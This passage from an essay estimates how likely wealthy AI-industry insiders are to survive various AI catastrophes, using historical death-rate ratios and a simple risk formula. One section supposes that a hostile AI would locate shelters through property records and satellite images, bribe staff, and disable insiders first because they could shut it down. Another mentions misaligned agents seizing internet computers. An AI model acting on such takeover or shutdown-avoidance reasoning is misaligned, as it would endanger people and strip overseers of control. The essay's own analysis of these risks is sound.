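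Insiders already in Australia or New Zealand, with permission to stay, would be much better off than those in California. Under rationing, an engineer who could help restore communications might also receive more food than a retired investor.

### A long failure of power and supply

In September 2026, Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months, a group of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over computers across the entire internet. He estimated the economic harm at potentially hundreds of billions of dollars. A more serious attack that stopped electricity, water and deliveries for months could kill far more people.

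No past disaster in a modern country is a close match. Besieged Leningrad shows what can happen when a large city runs out of food and fuel, but its government still functioned and handed out rations. If payment systems failed, a person with $14 billion in shares might be unable to buy food. A house with a well, solar panels and a full storeroom would be more useful, and many farmers of modest means already own something like it.

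Wealthy insiders could easily be more likely to survive than their neighbours but less likely than most of humanity. Suppose the failure kills half the people in rich countries, which have about a sixth of the world's population, and 5% of people elsewhere, many of whom depend less on electricity and distant suppliers. About 12.5% of humanity would die. An insider in California with half the risk of other Americans would still have a 25% chance of dying, twice the world average.

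The figures in this example are invented, and poor countries that import food, fuel or medicine might suffer much more than these figures imply. But the example shows why a ratio measured inside one country can't simply go into the table.

### Violence against people in control

If people blamed AI companies for mass deaths or mass poverty, insiders could become targets. They would be easy to recognise, and much of the public already knows that some of them expected a disaster. As long as police and courts worked, rich insiders could probably protect themselves better than almost anyone. They would be in most danger if the state collapsed or a new government saw them as enemies.

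In such a case the risk ratio could rise above 1. British officers in the First World War died at about 1.7 times the rate of other ranks, and the ratio was similar for Cambodian men from more educated families compared with other men. If a catastrophe killed 30% of humanity, a ratio of 1.7 would mean that 51% of insiders died. The ratio couldn't be that high in a catastrophe that killed 60%, because more than 100% of insiders would have to die. But violence against a small group doesn't by itself kill a tenth of humanity. It would more likely follow a pandemic, war or shortage, and remove some of the protection insiders had until then.

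A government might also decide that it needed AI insiders. Stalin's police imprisoned leading aircraft and rocket engineers but kept them working. Most states would want people who could build or control advanced AI, so those people might survive, even if they were not free. Shareholders with no technical knowledge would have less to offer.

Insiders could also be on the winning side. Scribner (2026) reports in *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most* that Altman most fears humans losing control of AI, or AI concentrating enormous power in one person, company or country. If one company or government used AI to dominate everyone else, its leaders could be very safe while their rivals were in great danger. The shared-fate argument gives little reassurance here, because someone who expects to win has no reason to expect the losers' fate.

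### If the AI is hostile

A hostile AI, unlike a plague, might search for people who had escaped it. It could locate a shelter using property records, building permits, satellite images, and the phones of guards and suppliers. It could also deceive or bribe the staff, or cut off the owner's communications with anyone who might help. Distance and secrecy protected some people in earlier disasters, but they would be much less effective against a hostile AI.

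Such a system might try to disable insiders first, since some of them would know how to shut it down or could order others to do so. Insiders could then be at greater risk than everyone else, with no state strong enough to protect them.

A hostile AI might leave some people alive because it needed their work. AI Impacts points out that AI systems need electricity from a grid that people run, so an AI that suddenly killed everyone would probably destroy itself too. But it would need power-station workers, miners and chip-factory technicians rather than founders or investors, and only until machines could do the same work. A few engineers at AI companies might be useful for a time, but not because they were wealthy.

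### Whether the remaining risk is enough to deter them

The historical ratios suggest that insiders couldn't safely ignore a catastrophe. With a ratio of 0.5, an insider has a 15% chance of dying when 30% of humanity dies. That is about the risk an ordinary British soldier faced if he served throughout the First World War. Even a refuge that lowered the ratio to 0.1 would leave a 3% chance of death.

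Insiders who survived could still lose close friends and relatives, their company and most of their fortune. An insider with ten close friends and relatives outside the refuge, each with a 30% chance of dying, would have a 97% chance of losing at least one if the deaths were independent. Someone who already has $14 billion would gain little comfort from another $14 billion, so it would be strange to risk everything for it.

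But people accept large risks for things other than comfort. Before 1550, perhaps 15% to 30% of noblemen died in battle, and others kept going to war because their position and reputation depended on it. An insider may care more about being the person who built superintelligence, or about keeping it from a rival, than about money. The rates in the table also apply only if the catastrophe happens, so an insider who thinks that unlikely will give them little weight.

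How much wealth weakens the incentive depends on which disasters the insider expects. Let e be the chance of extinction and c the chance of a non-extinction catastrophe. Then

insider's total risk = e + (c × R × M)

If extinction and the lesser catastrophe each have a 10% chance, and the lesser catastrophe kills 30% of humanity, the total risk of death is 13% for someone with no special protection, 11.5% with a ratio of 0.5 and 10.3% with a ratio of 0.1. For anyone who agrees with Hubinger about extinction, even an excellent refuge removes only about a fifth of the risk. If the insider thinks extinction is impossible, the risks are 3%, 1.5% and 0.3%, and the same refuge removes nine-tenths of the risk.

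Wealth is therefore most likely to make people less cautious if they take mass death seriously but dismiss extinction. Some influential people may think this way. According to Obsolete, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, has described the "existential" risk of AI as very many people being harmed or killed, and worries mainly about people misusing AI.

Self-interest also gives insiders little reason to prevent harms that mostly fall on other people. According to Forster, Altman told Politico in October 2026 that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits. He gave hacking and scams as examples and ruled out "really catastrophic risk". Many disasters worse than a wave of scams but less severe than human extinction could kill a large number of people and very few AI executives.

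### Protection they only believe in

An insider's decisions depend on how safe they think they are. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe that kills 30% of humanity, and an insider's true ratio is 0.7. Their real chance of dying in it is 2.1%. If a salesman has convinced them that their bunker lowers their ratio to 0.1, they will think the chance is 0.3%. A shelter that would fail can therefore weaken the incentive to be careful as much as one that would work.

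Some insiders seem to be preparing. Harrison Dupré (2025) links their shelters and supplies to a growing fear of AI in *Numerous Billionaires Preparing for End of Society*. Shortly after Coxon's resignation, The Korea Daily's *AI developers resigning* (September 2026) reported that tech workers were buying bunkers.

Buying a shelter is better evidence that someone takes the danger seriously than that they expect to escape it. A $10 million shelter would cost a person with $14 billion about 0.07% of their wealth. Buying it could be sensible even if they thought it had only a 1 in 100 chance of saving their life.
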